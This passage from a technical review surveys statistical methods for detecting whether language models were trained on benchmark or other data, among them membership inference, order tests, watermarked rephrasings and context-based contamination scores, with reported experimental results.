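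Niu, Ge and Huang (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Training Data Auditing of Large Language Models*, combine the evidence from each document's passages into one score. They then compare the suspect and comparison documents with a test that shuffles documents between the two sets. They prove that this controls false positives even when the documents' scores depend on one another. The proof assumes that the documents are exchangeable, meaning that if the model had seen none of them, swapping documents between the sets would not change the distribution of the scores. The method handles the repeated passages in the blog experiment, but a difference in date or difficulty between the sets would still violate the assumption.

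### Why the false positive rate is unknown

Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained*, argue that the problem is more fundamental than badly chosen comparison sets. They focus on data owners who want to prove in court that a developer used their work, but the argument also applies to benchmark audits.

Zhang and colleagues define the false positive rate of such a test by imagining a developer who collects the suspect data, then flips a coin to decide whether to remove it before training. The rate is the share of models trained without the data that the test would still flag. Measuring it directly would require training many such models, but an outside auditor of a commercial model has neither the training data nor the exact procedure, and couldn't afford even one run.

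Auditors therefore tend to measure how often the test flags other unseen texts in the one model that exists instead. Zhang and colleagues show with an extreme example that the two rates can differ. Suppose a model that was not trained on text x has a loss of 0 on x in half of all possible training runs and 1 in the other half. Its loss on every other unseen text is always 1. A test that flags any loss below 0.5 would wrongly flag x half the time, but an auditor who tried the test on the other texts would measure a false positive rate of zero.

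An auditor who counts how often a model's responses closely match a dataset also needs to know how often they would match without training on that data. Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Blackbox Dataset Inference for LLM*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on a public set of questions and answers, then counted the responses that were very close to the answers in the dataset. In one category of 1,773 questions, they found 151 such responses. This was weak evidence of training on the dataset, because the original model, whose training data ended before the dataset came out, had already given 135. In another category of 2,136 questions, the count rose from 168 to 869, which was strong evidence.

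Zhou and colleagues apply this idea by training one group of reference models with the dataset and another without it, then checking which group the suspect model resembles more. The test was highly accurate on the models they tried, but it became unreliable when a developer had trained on fewer than half of the samples. It also relies on other models to estimate how the suspect model would have behaved without the dataset, and the suspect model might have behaved differently.

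### Which audits the argument rules out

The argument applies to most outside audits of existing benchmarks. The auditor chooses the comparison set after the benchmark is public, often by taking newer questions or another split of the same benchmark, and cannot confirm from the model's outputs alone that the two sets match. Zarzecki and colleagues got false positives with LLM Dataset Inference when they used test splits as the comparison sets for training splits that OLMo 2 had not seen.

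Choosing texts from just before and just after the model's training cutoff reduces the shift between the two sets, but Zhang and colleagues point out that it can also remove the signal. A model with a cutoff of February 2023 may have been trained on research papers that the developer collected a year earlier. All the suspect papers from February 2023 would then be non-members, even if the developer had trained on thousands of older ones.

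A given audit may still be right despite these problems. A test can be right most of the time even if nobody can calculate its error rate, and a researcher choosing a benchmark needs less certainty than a court. But an auditor cannot present p = 0.001 as a one-in-a-thousand chance of a false accusation, because that figure leaves out the chance that the comparison set was a poor match.

### Designs that escape it

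If a short prompt makes a model reproduce a long, unpredictable passage verbatim, the auditor hardly needs a comparison set. Zhang and colleagues estimate the false positive rate as at most roughly the number of prompts tried divided by the number of plausible outputs. A long passage has an enormous number of plausible outputs, so this bound is very low. The word-for-word reproduction of SWE-bench Verified tasks is evidence of this kind. The same reasoning fails for a multiple-choice answer, because a model that never saw the question has a one-in-four chance of producing the right letter. Failure to extract an item is also weak evidence that the item is clean.

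When a model is fully open, researchers can repeat part of its training to compare versions that did and did not see particular documents. Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, re-ran a 50-billion-token stage of training for the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model. They prepared 7,814 pairs of documents matched for source, length and difficulty, and inserted one document from each pair, chosen by coin flip, into the training data. The developer's original run used the same data in the same order without these insertions, so it served as the model that had not seen them.

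For previously unseen documents inserted once, 13 pairs were enough to detect training with 80% power at a 5% false positive rate. Replacing the original run with one that used a different data order raised the number only to 14. Using the published model from before this training stage raised it to 87. These numbers apply when the auditor has matched pairs and a closely related model, and few auditors have either.

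The experiment also shows why a second model is not enough on its own. Inserting a research paper lowered its average loss by 0.0232 more than that of its held-out partner. But the loss on papers that Banaei and colleagues never inserted was also 0.0421 lower in the new model than in the original. They attribute this to a domain-wide shift, since the new model had trained on other papers of the same kind. An auditor who compared only the two models' losses would have mistaken this larger effect for exposure.

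**Reweighting the comparison set.** Even, Berenfeld and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evaluation of Membership Inference Attacks*, borrow a method that medical researchers use when they cannot run a randomized trial. A classifier estimates the probability π that a text belongs to the member group, using only the text itself. Each non-member gets a weight of π / (1 − π), so non-members that resemble members count for more.

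One experiment used a small Pythia model fine-tuned on titles of White House press statements from the Biden administration, with titles from the second Trump administration as non-members. Using the loss to separate the two groups gave an AUROC above 0.95, almost entirely because the language differed between administrations. After reweighting, the AUROC was about 0.6, close to the result when the non-members were unseen titles from the Biden years.

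This method can remove a large shift, but it replaces one assumption with two others. Every kind of member text must also appear among the non-members, and the classifier must capture every difference that affects the scores. Small shifts are harder to remove. In the blog experiment, a classifier with an AUROC of 0.520 would have given all the texts nearly equal weights, so reweighting would have changed little.

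The cleanest solution is to choose the comparison set at random before anyone can train on the benchmark. Suppose the benchmark's developers write 2,000 questions, randomly choose 1,000 to publish and keep the rest private. If publication had no effect on the model, the labels "published" and "private" are arbitrary, so an auditor can shuffle them many times and recompute the difference in scores between the two groups each time. If 4 of 999 shuffles give a difference at least as large as the real one, the p-value is (4 + 1) / (999 + 1), or 0.005.

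*The Null Is the Hard Part* (2026) proves that this p-value is valid for any score and any number of items. The paper is about image generators, but its proof holds for any type of model. Zhang and colleagues prove a similar result for one published text chosen at random from N alternatives. If the test flags the model only when the published text ranks among the k most familiar, the false positive rate is at most k/N. The extreme example above is no longer a problem, because the probability comes from the random choice of text, which the auditor knows, instead of from unknown training runs.

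The proof requires that the choice did not affect the model in any other way. Zhang and colleagues imagine that J.K. Rowling had picked Harry Potter's name at random from a list that also contained "Leo Osborne". The published name would still be more familiar to a model trained on none of her books, because reviews, fan sites and encyclopedia articles repeat it. Zhang and colleagues make the same objection to the unpublished drafts in Maini and colleagues' example, and add that a final version usually differs in quality from its drafts.

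The objection is weaker for benchmarks. A model that trains on pages where people solve or paraphrase the published questions has seen close variants of them, and an audit should detect that. But general discussion of a question's topic could also make the question more familiar to the model without revealing its content, and the shuffling test would not distinguish the two cases.

The private half must also stay secret, but an auditor who sends its questions to a commercial model gives them to the developer, who could include them in later training. A larger obstacle is that a benchmark's creators must make the random choice before publishing it, and an auditor cannot add it afterwards.

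## Comparison sets made by construction: synthetic text, item order and inserted markers

An auditor who cannot find unseen questions that match a benchmark can try to make a comparison set. The auditor can have a language model write new text in the benchmark's style, or compare the benchmark with shuffled copies of itself. A benchmark's creators can also write several versions of each question and publish only one. Each method depends on an assumption about how the two sets came to differ.

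### Synthetic endings

The simplest approach is to have a chatbot paraphrase the suspect texts. Zhao and colleagues tried this with GPT-4 Turbo, and a small text classifier could distinguish the originals from the paraphrases with an AUROC of 0.990. The paraphrases overused words such as "remarkable" and "moreover".

Their own method, Post-Hoc Dataset Inference, produces much closer imitations.

1. The auditor cuts the suspect documents into snippets of at most 64 tokens, shuffles them and sets 2,000 aside.
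2. The auditor fine-tunes a language model on the remaining snippets. Zhao and colleagues used Llama 3 8B as this generator.
3. The auditor cuts each of the 2,000 snippets in half, and the generator writes a new ending for each first half. The real endings become the suspect set and the synthetic endings the comparison set.
4. On half of these pairs, the auditor trains two classifiers to tell synthetic endings from real ones. One uses only the text, and the other also uses the audited model's membership scores.
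5. On the other half, a t-test checks whether the combined classifier separates the endings better than the text-only classifier does.

In one example, a patent about carrying athletic equipment continues with hockey sticks in the original and with basketballs in the synthetic version. The small classifier distinguished synthetic endings from real ones with an AUROC of only 0.522. But an even smaller difference caused the false positive on the blog posts, so the method still needs the last two steps.

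For a real ending x and a synthetic ending x′, let c(x) be a classifier's estimate of the probability that x is synthetic. The t-test uses the average over all pairs of

D = [c_comb(x′) − c_comb(x)] − [c_text(x′) − c_text(x)]

Suppose the text-only classifier gives the synthetic ending 0.52 and the real one 0.49, while the combined classifier gives them 0.56 and 0.47. The gaps are 0.03 and 0.09, so D is 0.09 − 0.03 = 0.06. If the audited model never saw the text, its scores should add no useful information, and D should average zero or less.

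The method also requires every membership score to have a positive weight. This keeps high perplexity from counting as evidence that a text came from the suspect set when the synthetic text is easier to predict than the suspect text, but it does not help when the synthetic text is harder to predict.

Zhao and colleagues tested the method on the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model and 16 subsets of the Pile. With a cut-off of 0.05, every result was correct. The p-values were at most 0.04 for text from the training split and at least 0.06 for unseen text. Four of the unseen subsets would have been false positives at the cut-off of 0.1 that Maini and colleagues used. The p-value was 0.01 for the blog posts in the fine-tuning data and 0.13 for the unseen ones.

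The detections also held on four other Pythia models, from 410 million to 6.9 billion parameters. However, Zhao and colleagues discarded a different share of outliers for each model size, from 20% for the smallest to 1% for the largest. An auditor who doesn't know the right answers would have no obvious way to choose this share.

The method assumes that the text-only classifier captures every difference in the text that could affect the membership scores. The Pile results give some reason to doubt this. Adding the scores raised the AUROC on 7 of the 16 subsets that the model had not trained on. The AUROC rose from 0.514 to 0.539 (p = 0.07) for unseen European Parliament proceedings, but only from 0.560 to 0.568 (p = 0.04) for Wikipedia text that the model had trained on. A large model's loss may reflect aspects of style that a two-layer classifier misses.

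The generator also needs a large corpus. Zhao and colleagues allowed between about 13,000 and 98,000 snippets per Pile subset. The test portion of GSM8K has 1,319 problems of about 60 tokens each, enough for some 2,500 snippets of 32 tokens. After setting 2,000 aside, the auditor would have about 500 left to train the generator. When Zhao and colleagues used poorer imitations, the p-value was 1.0 even for text in the training data, so a weak generator can make the test miss exposure. Zarzecki and colleagues later tried Post-Hoc Dataset Inference and two other detectors on benchmark-sized datasets.

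### The order test

Benchmark files usually list their items in a fixed order. A model trained on such a file can learn the order as well as the items. *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (Oren, Meister and colleagues, 2023) uses this to test for contamination without needing questions from outside the benchmark.

1. The auditor joins the items in their published order and computes the log-probability of the whole sequence.
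2. The auditor does the same for m random orders of the same items.
3. If k of the random orders score at least as high as the published one, the p-value is (k + 1) / (m + 1).

A benchmark with three items has six possible orders. Suppose its creators picked one at random and the model was never trained on the file. The model may still assign a much higher probability to one order than to the others, perhaps because that order puts two similar questions next to each other. But the chance that the creators picked that order is one in six, whichever order it is.

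The same argument works for any number of items and any kind of text. Every order contains the same questions, so their dates, topics and difficulty cannot favour the published one. The argument requires exchangeability, meaning that every order was equally likely before publication. If this holds, the auditor can sample the results a clean model would give instead of estimating them from other texts.

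This simple version has two drawbacks. With 100 shuffles, the p-value can't fall below 1/101, or about 0.01. The published order must also beat nearly all the others, which is difficult if the model has strong preferences of its own. Oren and colleagues therefore developed a sharded version, which divides the benchmark into r blocks of consecutive items. For each block i, the auditor computes

sᵢ = log P(published order) − average of log P(shuffled orders)

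A t-test then checks whether the average of s₁, …, sᵣ is above zero. A benchmark of 1,000 items might be split into 50 blocks of 20. The published order now only has to do better than the average shuffle, and the p-value has no fixed minimum. The guarantee becomes approximate, because the t-test assumes independent items and needs enough blocks to be accurate.

### How many copies the order test needs

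To measure the test's power, Oren and colleagues trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on 20.2 billion tokens, mostly from Wikipedia. They added ten benchmark sets, each in a random but fixed order, and varied the number of copies.

| Benchmark set | Items | Copies | p-value, sharded test |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 1,000 | 1 | 0.156 |
| HellaSwag | 1,000 | 1 | 0.478 |
| OpenbookQA | 500 | 1 | 0.462 |
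| MNLI | 1,000 | 10 | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| TruthfulQA | 1,000 | 10 | 3 × 10⁻¹³ |
| Natural Questions | 1,000 | 10 | about 0 |
| PIQA | 1,000 | 50 | about 0 |
| MMLU, professional psychology | 611 | 50 | about 0 |
| MMLU, professional law | 1,533 | 50 | about 0 |
| MMLU, high school psychology | 544 | 100 | about 0 |

The test detected every set with ten or more copies and none with a single copy. In a second experiment with one to seven copies, it began to detect sets at two copies and became reliable at around four. These results don't isolate the effect of benchmark size, because the sets with fewer than 1,000 items had either one copy or at least 50. No set had fewer than 500 items, so the results provide little evidence about a benchmark as small as the AIME.

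Oren and colleagues then tested four public models on eight benchmarks. Apart from MMLU, the only significant result was for Mistral-7B on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, with a p-value of 0.001. They ran about 30 tests, so the chance of at least one result this small on clean data was about 3%. They advised caution and did not call the result proof of contamination. Based on the experiment with known copies, they concluded that the models were unlikely to have seen most of the benchmarks more than two to ten times. This conclusion covers only copies in the published order.

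### When the published order isn't random

Benchmark creators do not always shuffle their items. MMLU consists of 57 separate files, and on 14 of them the order test flagged at least one of two models that should have been clean: GPT-2, which is older than MMLU, and BioMedLM, which was trained only on medical literature. Oren and colleagues excluded these files and got combined p-values of 0.014 for Llama 2 and 0.011 for Mistral on the remaining 43. They treated these results as suggestive because excluding files had invalidated the test's formal guarantee.

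Xu, Wu and Ryu (2026), in *Measuring Pretraining Contamination in Public Medical Vision-Language Benchmarks*, found a similar problem in PathVQA, a set of questions about pathology images. LLaVA-OneVision, a general model for images and text, assigned higher probability to the published order (p = 0.002), but so did their control, BLIP-2, an older non-medical model (p = 0.0016). They attributed this to the file grouping questions by source slide.

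Their second control, InstructBLIP, showed no such preference on PathVQA (p = 1.000). An auditor who had used only this control could have mistaken the grouping for contamination. Xu and colleagues also sorted the questions into an arbitrary order, and the preference disappeared. This check can't distinguish the two explanations, because sorting would remove the preference whether it came from a memorized order or from the grouping.

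Some audits use the test without such controls. *MEGAVERSE* (Ahuja, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2023) applied it to six multilingual benchmarks with a cut-off of 0.001, and reported that four (PAWS-X, XCOPA, XQuAD and XRiSAWOZ) were contaminated for the instruction-tuned 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2, Mistral and Gemma. The three developers may well have trained on the same public files, but a file with a non-random order could also produce this result. XRiSAWOZ consists of conversations, and a file that keeps their turns in sequence is not exchangeable. The audit did not flag Gemma's base model, but one clean result doesn't rule out an ordering effect, as InstructBLIP shows.

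### What hides contamination from the order test

A model can learn the order of items only if it processes several of them together. *STAMP Your Content* points out that the test therefore assumes large parts of the benchmark share a context window, the text a model can process at once. If a developer turns each question into a separate training example and shuffles the examples, the published order is lost. The test's power is then no higher than its false positive rate, even if the model trained on every question many times.

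*Excess Separability* describes the order test as detecting contamination of the dataset "as a file". The test misses paraphrased questions, files in a different format, questions that enter the training data one at a time, such as in forum posts, and the sources experts used to write the questions. A significant result on a properly shuffled benchmark is therefore strong evidence of exposure, but a non-significant result rules out very little.

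### Rephrased releases

Before releasing a benchmark, its creators can insert random strings or randomly replace letters with look-alike characters, then later check whether a model assigns a higher probability to these marks than to other random ones. But look-alike characters change how the text splits into tokens. *STAMP Your Content* reports that they cut the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model's accuracy on TriviaQA from 52.7% to 23.6%.

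STAMP, the method that the paper proposes, rewords the questions instead.

1. A language model writes several rephrasings of each question, each with a different watermark.
2. The creators choose one version at random, publish it and keep the others private.
3. Once a model is available to test, the auditor measures its perplexity on the published version of each question and subtracts the average perplexity on the private versions.
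4. A paired t-test checks whether the average difference is below zero, after clipping extreme values.

The watermark is a hidden pattern in the choice of words. At each step, a secret key and the preceding tokens determine a random "green" part of the vocabulary. The rephrasing model raises the scores of the green tokens, so it picks them more often. Changing the key changes the green tokens, and so the wording of the question.

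PaCoST, an earlier method, compares a human-written question with a machine's rewording, which is not a fair test. A word-count classifier distinguished original texts from their rewordings with AUROCs of 0.66 to 0.86, but published from private rewordings with AUROCs of only 0.51 to 0.57. Using rewordings on both sides also addresses much of Zhang and colleagues' objection about the side effects of publication, because general discussion of a question's topic should make all its rewordings more familiar to the model, not only the published one.

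The argument is strongest if the creators make a separate random choice for each question, but the experiments used one choice for a whole benchmark. With one published and five private versions, there is a one-in-six chance that the published version is the one a clean model finds easiest. The much smaller p-values from the t-test are therefore valid only if no key makes the text systematically easier to predict. The random choice doesn't guarantee this, but it seems a reasonable assumption because the green tokens change with the context.

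### Detecting a single exposure

The main experiment continued training the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model on 6.7 billion tokens. The data included 1,000 questions from each of four benchmarks, with each question inserted once at a random place between web documents. Each benchmark made up less than 0.001% of the data. The table shows the p-values for STAMP and for versions without the watermark or the pairing.

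| Benchmark | STAMP | No watermark | No pairing |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.00012 | 0.02 | 0.14 |
| ARC-Challenge | 0.00028 | 0.0051 | 0.07 |
| MMLU | 0.0007 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| GSM8K | 0.0000066 | 0.0014 | 0.02 |

Pairing matters most because questions differ much more from one another than two versions of the same question do. The watermark lowered the p-values by a further factor of 18 to 212, perhaps because its slightly unusual wording is easier for a model to memorize. Five standard single-item scores still had AUROCs of about 0.5 in separating the published versions from the private ones, so the detection came entirely from pooling the pairs.

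The order test could not have detected this exposure, because each question appeared only once and separately from the others. STAMP gave p-values of about 0.001 with 600 questions and still detected contamination when only 40% of a benchmark's questions were in the training data.

To check for false positives, the researchers tested five existing models on four benchmarks and two other collections of text that the models could not have seen in rephrased form. The lowest of the 30 p-values was 0.12. They also tested contaminated models on held-out texts with the same public watermark key, to see whether a familiar watermark alone would trigger a detection. The six p-values were between 0.07 and 0.73. If the 36 tests were independent, finding no p-value below 0.05 would be compatible with a true false positive rate of up to about 8% at that cut-off.

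Whether STAMP would work on current models is less certain. Detection weakened as the researchers added other training text, although the decline slowed after about 4 billion tokens. The main training stage of the largest *K2-Horizon* model used more than 2,000 times as many tokens as this experiment. Larger models memorize more, which could offset some of the loss, but the experiment did not test this.

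Rephrasing also changed some scores by about three percentage points, although the five models kept the same ranking on all four rephrased benchmarks. Llama 3 8B's score on GSM8K, for example, rose from 51.8% to 54.9%. Benchmark creators would need to check that each rephrased question still has the same answer.

### Looking for the watermark in a model's predictions

An auditor can also look for the watermark without any private versions. *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (2024) showed that a model trained on watermarked text slightly prefers the green tokens. *Detecting Benchmark Contamination Through Watermarking* (Sander, Fernandez and colleagues, 2025) applied this to benchmarks. The auditor feeds the published questions to the model and counts how often its most likely next token at each position is green. If the green list contains half the vocabulary, a clean model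 should pick green tokens about half the time.

For N predictions with G green tokens, the approximate test statistic is

z = (G − N/2) / (√N / 2)

In one experiment, 53% of 47,000 predictions were green, which gives a z-score of about 13 and a p-value near 10⁻³⁸. The same 53% in 1,000 predictions would give a z-score of 1.9 and a p-value of 0.03, so short benchmarks are much harder to test.

The auditor must count each combination of context and predicted token only once, because repeated phrases would otherwise count as independent evidence. According to *How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?* (2025), the calculation is also valid only if the watermark acts on each token separately. The paper gives p-values of 0.93 and 0.76 for two green-list methods but 0.000001 for WaterMax, which does not meet this condition.

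Sander and colleagues trained 1-billion-parameter models from scratch on 10 billion tokens. They replaced 4, 8 or 16 of the 10,000 training steps with steps on watermarked benchmark text. The table shows the p-value and the percentage-point rise in accuracy on questions formatted differently than in training.

| Contaminated steps | ARC-Easy (112,000 tokens) | ARC-Challenge (64,000 tokens) | MMLU subset (325,000 tokens) |
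|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.13 |
| 4 | 0.001, +4.3 | 0.06, +3.1 | 0.000002, +5.1 |
| 8 | 0.000003, +9.5 | 0.00003, +9.9 | below 10⁻¹², +10.2 |
| 16 | below 10⁻¹², +18.2 | below 10⁻¹², +24.9 | below 10⁻¹², +23.5 |

Unlike most detection experiments, this one measured both exposure and score inflation. On the smallest benchmark, contamination added 3.1 points, but the detection test was not significant at the 5% level. The p-value is not an upper bound on the probability that the model is clean, though Sander and colleagues describe it as one.

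STAMP appears to be more sensitive than the green-token test. *STAMP Your Content* compared the two on a model trained on 2 billion tokens that included each question four times. The green-token test gave p-values of 0.61 for ARC-Challenge and 0.13 for MMLU, while STAMP's were close to zero. The comparison put the green-token test at a disadvantage by using a weaker watermark than the one in the table above. That test also loses power if the audited model and the rephrasing model tokenize text differently.

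### Which method an auditor can use

| Method | Main assumption | Weakest exposure detected | Text needed | Access to the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post-Hoc Dataset Inference | The text-only classifier captures every relevant difference | One pass of fine-tuning | Thousands of snippets, plus more to train the generator | Token probabilities |
| Order test | The published order was random | Two copies for some sets, about four for reliable detection | About 1,000 items in the experiments | Probabilities of long sequences |
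| STAMP | The published version was a random choice, and no key is easier | One copy | About 600 items | Token probabilities |
| Green-token test | The key splits the vocabulary at random | Four contaminated training steps | More than 64,000 tokens at that exposure | The most likely token at each position |

STAMP and the green-token test cannot show whether a model trained on the original version of a benchmark that is already public. Training on the original MMLU should not make a model prefer one new rewording to another, so marking the questions now could only reveal later training on the marked version. DyePack has the same limitation because it mixes specially designed samples into a test set before release, then checks whether models respond to them. Xu and colleagues ruled it out for their medical benchmarks for this reason.

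Of these methods, only Post-Hoc Dataset Inference and the order test can be applied to existing benchmarks. Post-Hoc Dataset Inference can in principle detect exposure even after a developer has shuffled the questions, but few benchmarks contain enough text to train the generator. The order test needs much less text, but its p-value is only as reliable as the evidence that the published order was random. Oren and colleagues therefore ask benchmark creators to shuffle their items before release and say publicly that they did.

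## Tests that watch the model respond: added examples and unfinished questions

Besides Post-Hoc Dataset Inference and the order test, auditors of an existing benchmark have two more options. They can measure how the model's confidence in one question changes when another question from the benchmark comes first, or they can cut a question short and check whether the model finishes it. Auditors can run either test without a comparison set, but they need one to interpret the result.

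### The CoDeC score

Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues (2025) introduced CoDeC, short for Contamination Detection via Context, in *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning*.

1. The auditor computes the average log-probability per token of an item x on its own.
2. The auditor puts another randomly chosen item from the same dataset in front of x and computes the average for x again. Both averages leave out the first ten tokens of x, where the switch between texts disturbs the predictions.
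3. The difference is Δ(x) = (average with the added item) − (average without it).
4. The score is the share of items for which Δ(x) is below zero.

The next table applies this to five items with invented numbers.

| Item | Alone | After another item | Δ | Confidence fell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2.10 | −1.85 | +0.25 | No |
| 2 | −1.60 | −1.72 | −0.12 | Yes |
| 3 | −2.45 | −2.20 | +0.25 | No |
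| 4 | −0.90 | −1.30 | −0.40 | Yes |
| 5 | −1.95 | −1.97 | −0.02 | Yes |

Confidence fell for three of the five items, so the score is 60%. Only the sign of each change matters, so the drop of 0.02 on item 5 counts as much as the drop of 0.40 on item 4.

Zawalski and colleagues explain the score by how much a model can learn from an extra example. If the model has not trained on a dataset, one example supplies the format, vocabulary and style, which makes the next item easier to predict. In one case, Pythia 1.4B, which had not trained on GSM8K, gave a GSM8K problem about the number of pupils in a class a higher probability when one about ticket prices came before it. A model that has trained on the dataset has already learned these features, and the added text can interfere with its memorized sequences. When the researchers put one physics abstract from the Pile in front of another, the probabilities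 of nearly all the tokens in the second one fell.

They also looked inside the 410-million-parameter Pythia model before and after it was fine-tuned on GSM8K. Before fine-tuning, the model drew partly on the preceding example. Afterwards, it relied almost entirely on a few tokens in the current question, and its score rose to 100%.

In Zawalski and colleagues' experiments, nearly all training datasets scored above 80% and nearly all unseen datasets scored below 60%. They therefore treated a score above 80% as strong evidence of contamination, a score below 60% as no evidence, and anything in between as ambiguous. On their 2026 project page, they lowered the 60% cut-off to 40%, so a score of 50% now counts as ambiguous.

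The scores stabilize at about 100 items, but some benchmarks have fewer. If 21 of the 30 problems in one year's AIME show a drop, the score is 70%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 52% to 83%, which overlaps all three of the original bands.

### What an AUROC of 99.9% shows

Zawalski and colleagues tested CoDeC on 13 models with public training data. They gave each dataset one score. CoDeC separated training datasets from unseen ones with an AUROC of 99.9%, compared with 89.6% for the zlib ratio, 78.5% for Min-K% Prob and 75.7% for the plain loss.

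The researchers took the unseen datasets from material that came out after the training data, to be sure the models had not trained on it. For models trained on the Pile, the training datasets included Wikipedia, GitHub code, research papers and web pages. The unseen datasets were 14 newer benchmarks, three books recently added to Project Gutenberg, news stories, product reviews, a web page about the war in Ukraine, a Linux system log, a meeting transcript, an internal chat log and a description of the project itself.

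These groups differ in much more than exposure. A blind classifier would easily distinguish a research abstract from a system log, but the paper does not report such a baseline. The 99.9% therefore shows that CoDeC can separate familiar kinds of text from unfamiliar ones, but an auditor usually needs to separate exposed benchmark questions from unexposed questions of the same kind. Among the unseen datasets, product reviews, news and one of the Gutenberg books scored highest, at up to 60%. Zawalski and colleagues point out that similar text is common in the training data.

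Two of their other experiments are harder to explain by a mismatch between datasets. In the first, they fine-tuned four models on one dataset at a time and compared the scores before and after. Across ten datasets, the score always rose above 90%. The dataset stayed the same, so the training must have caused the rise. But fine-tuning on a single dataset exposes a model to it much more strongly than a few copies among trillions of other tokens would.

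In the second, they scored six recent models on competition problems from different years. The median score was 5 to 15 percentage points lower for years after the model's training cutoff than for earlier years. This test is closer to a real audit, and the drop is smaller than the gap between 60% and 80%.

### High scores on questions the model never saw

When Zawalski and colleagues fine-tuned a Pythia model on part of MMLU, its contamination score was also high on the MMLU questions left out of the fine-tuning. Training on cropped or rephrased questions raised the score on the originals too. Scores rose slightly on other question-and-answer benchmarks but not on books.

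This makes CoDeC useful for detecting paraphrased test questions, which an overlap search can miss. But a high score does not prove that the test questions themselves were in the training data. Many benchmarks have a public training portion that developers may legitimately use, and a model that learned the format from that portion could get a high CoDeC score on the test portion without having seen any of it.

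The training history of OLMo 7B suggests the same thing. Its scores on its own training datasets had almost reached their final values by step 10,000 of 477,000. If the developers shuffled the data, the model had processed only about 2% of it by then and had not yet trained on most of the sampled items. It had already learned the kind of text, which was enough for a high score. Zarzecki and colleagues likewise got high scores for the seen and unseen parts of the Pile at all four Pythia sizes they tested.

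However, one result suggests that familiarity with a dataset's format does not always raise the score on unseen questions. Qwen2.5's developer deliberately trained on the GSM8K training questions and removed those that overlapped heavily with the test questions. Zawalski and colleagues measured scores of 100% on the training questions and 27% on the test questions, and took this as confirmation that the removal had worked. Perhaps familiarity raises the score mainly when the dataset is the last thing a model trained on, as in the MMLU experiment. An auditor of a closed model would not know whether it was.

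Some scores have little to do with the training data at all:

- OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B scored above 99% on every dataset. The model is so heavily optimized for chat that it keeps trying to end a plain text and start a conversation. Its confidence fell even when the added text was identical to the item.
- A mixture of four unrelated sources reached about 50% on several models, although each source scored below 20% by itself. Examples from one source did not help with the others.
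- A dataset that repeats one text scores 0% whether or not the model trained on it, because the added example gives the answer away.
- Labels such as "Question:" lower the score if they were missing from the training data, since the added example then teaches the model a new format.

Zawalski and colleagues recommend comparing several models on the same benchmark, including one too old to have seen it. This accounts for effects that come from the dataset, such as a mixture of topics, but not for those that come from the model, as with GPT-OSS.

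### Why the largest models score low

The 253-billion-parameter version of NVIDIA's Llama-Nemotron scored below 20% on every benchmark, while much smaller versions scored high on several. Zawalski and colleagues acknowledge that the training data differed between versions, but doubt that this explains the whole gap. They think larger models rely more on general knowledge and less on memorized items, much as a mathematician can solve an equation whose solution a child would memorize.

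The other possible reading is that the test gets weaker as models get larger. Zawalski and colleagues write that the score combines two opposing effects. The added example supplies information, which raises the model's confidence, but it also disturbs memorized sequences, which lowers it. If a larger model uses the information better, its score will fall even if it has memorized just as much.

Their results for Qwen2.5 support this second reading. The scores on the GSM8K training questions were 99% for the base model with 1.5 billion parameters, 68% for 7 billion, 70% for 14 billion and 45% for 72 billion. If all four models were trained on these questions, as the developer's report implies, the largest one is a false negative under the original cut-off of 60%.

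Direct measurements also show that larger models memorize more. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) trained four models of different sizes on the same 33.6 billion tokens. They gave each model the first 25 tokens of every training document and checked whether it produced the next 25 exactly. The smallest model did so for 76,648 documents and the largest, with 2.8 billion parameters, for 175,813.

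A large model may well both generalize better and memorize more. Either way, a low CoDeC score for a large model is weak evidence that its training data were clean. Some large models also score high. The 2026 project page lists scores of 88% for Meta's Llama 4 Scout and 84% for GLM-4.6 on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions. According to the page, a high score does not necessarily mean inflated accuracy, because a model may recognize the format of the questions without having seen the answers.

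### Unfinished questions: Qwen2.5 and MATH-500

In a completion test, the auditor gives the model the first 40%, 60% or 80% of a question and has it continue with the most likely token at each step. If the model reproduces the rest, the question was probably in its training data.

The best-known result of this kind concerns MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style mathematics problems. Researchers had reported that reinforcement learning, training that rewards good outputs, improved Qwen2.5 models' performance on it even when the rewards were random. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, suspected contamination. The table shows the percentage of problems that two base models finished exactly.

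| Benchmark | Problems | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, given 80% / 60% / 40% | Llama 3.1 8B, given 80% / 60% / 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 500 | 65.8 / 54.6 / 39.2 | 17.8 / 3.8 / 0.6 |
| AMC | 83 | 55.4 / 42.2 / 36.1 | 4.8 / 0 / 0 |
| AIME 2024 | 30 | 56.7 / 20.0 / 16.7 | 13.3 / 0 / 0 |
| AIME 2025 | 30 | 16.7 / 0 / 0 | 10.0 / 0 / 0 |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 | 100 | 5.0 / 0 / 0 | 5.0 / 0 / 0 |

The last two benchmarks are newer than Qwen2.5. If Qwen had completed the older problems through mathematical skill, it should also have completed some of these from the first 60%, but it completed none. In one MATH-500 example, Qwen received only "For how many positive integers n > 1 is". It completed the question as in the original, with 2²⁴ being a perfect nth power, and then gave the correct answer, 7. Llama continued with a different problem.

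Wu and colleagues also counted correct answers to the unfinished problems. Given 40% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B answered 41.2% correctly, compared with 72.2% when it had the full text. On AIME 2024 it solved four of the 30 problems whether it had 40% of the text or all of it. These results are unusually direct evidence that recall contributes to the published score, but they don't show how many points the exposure added.

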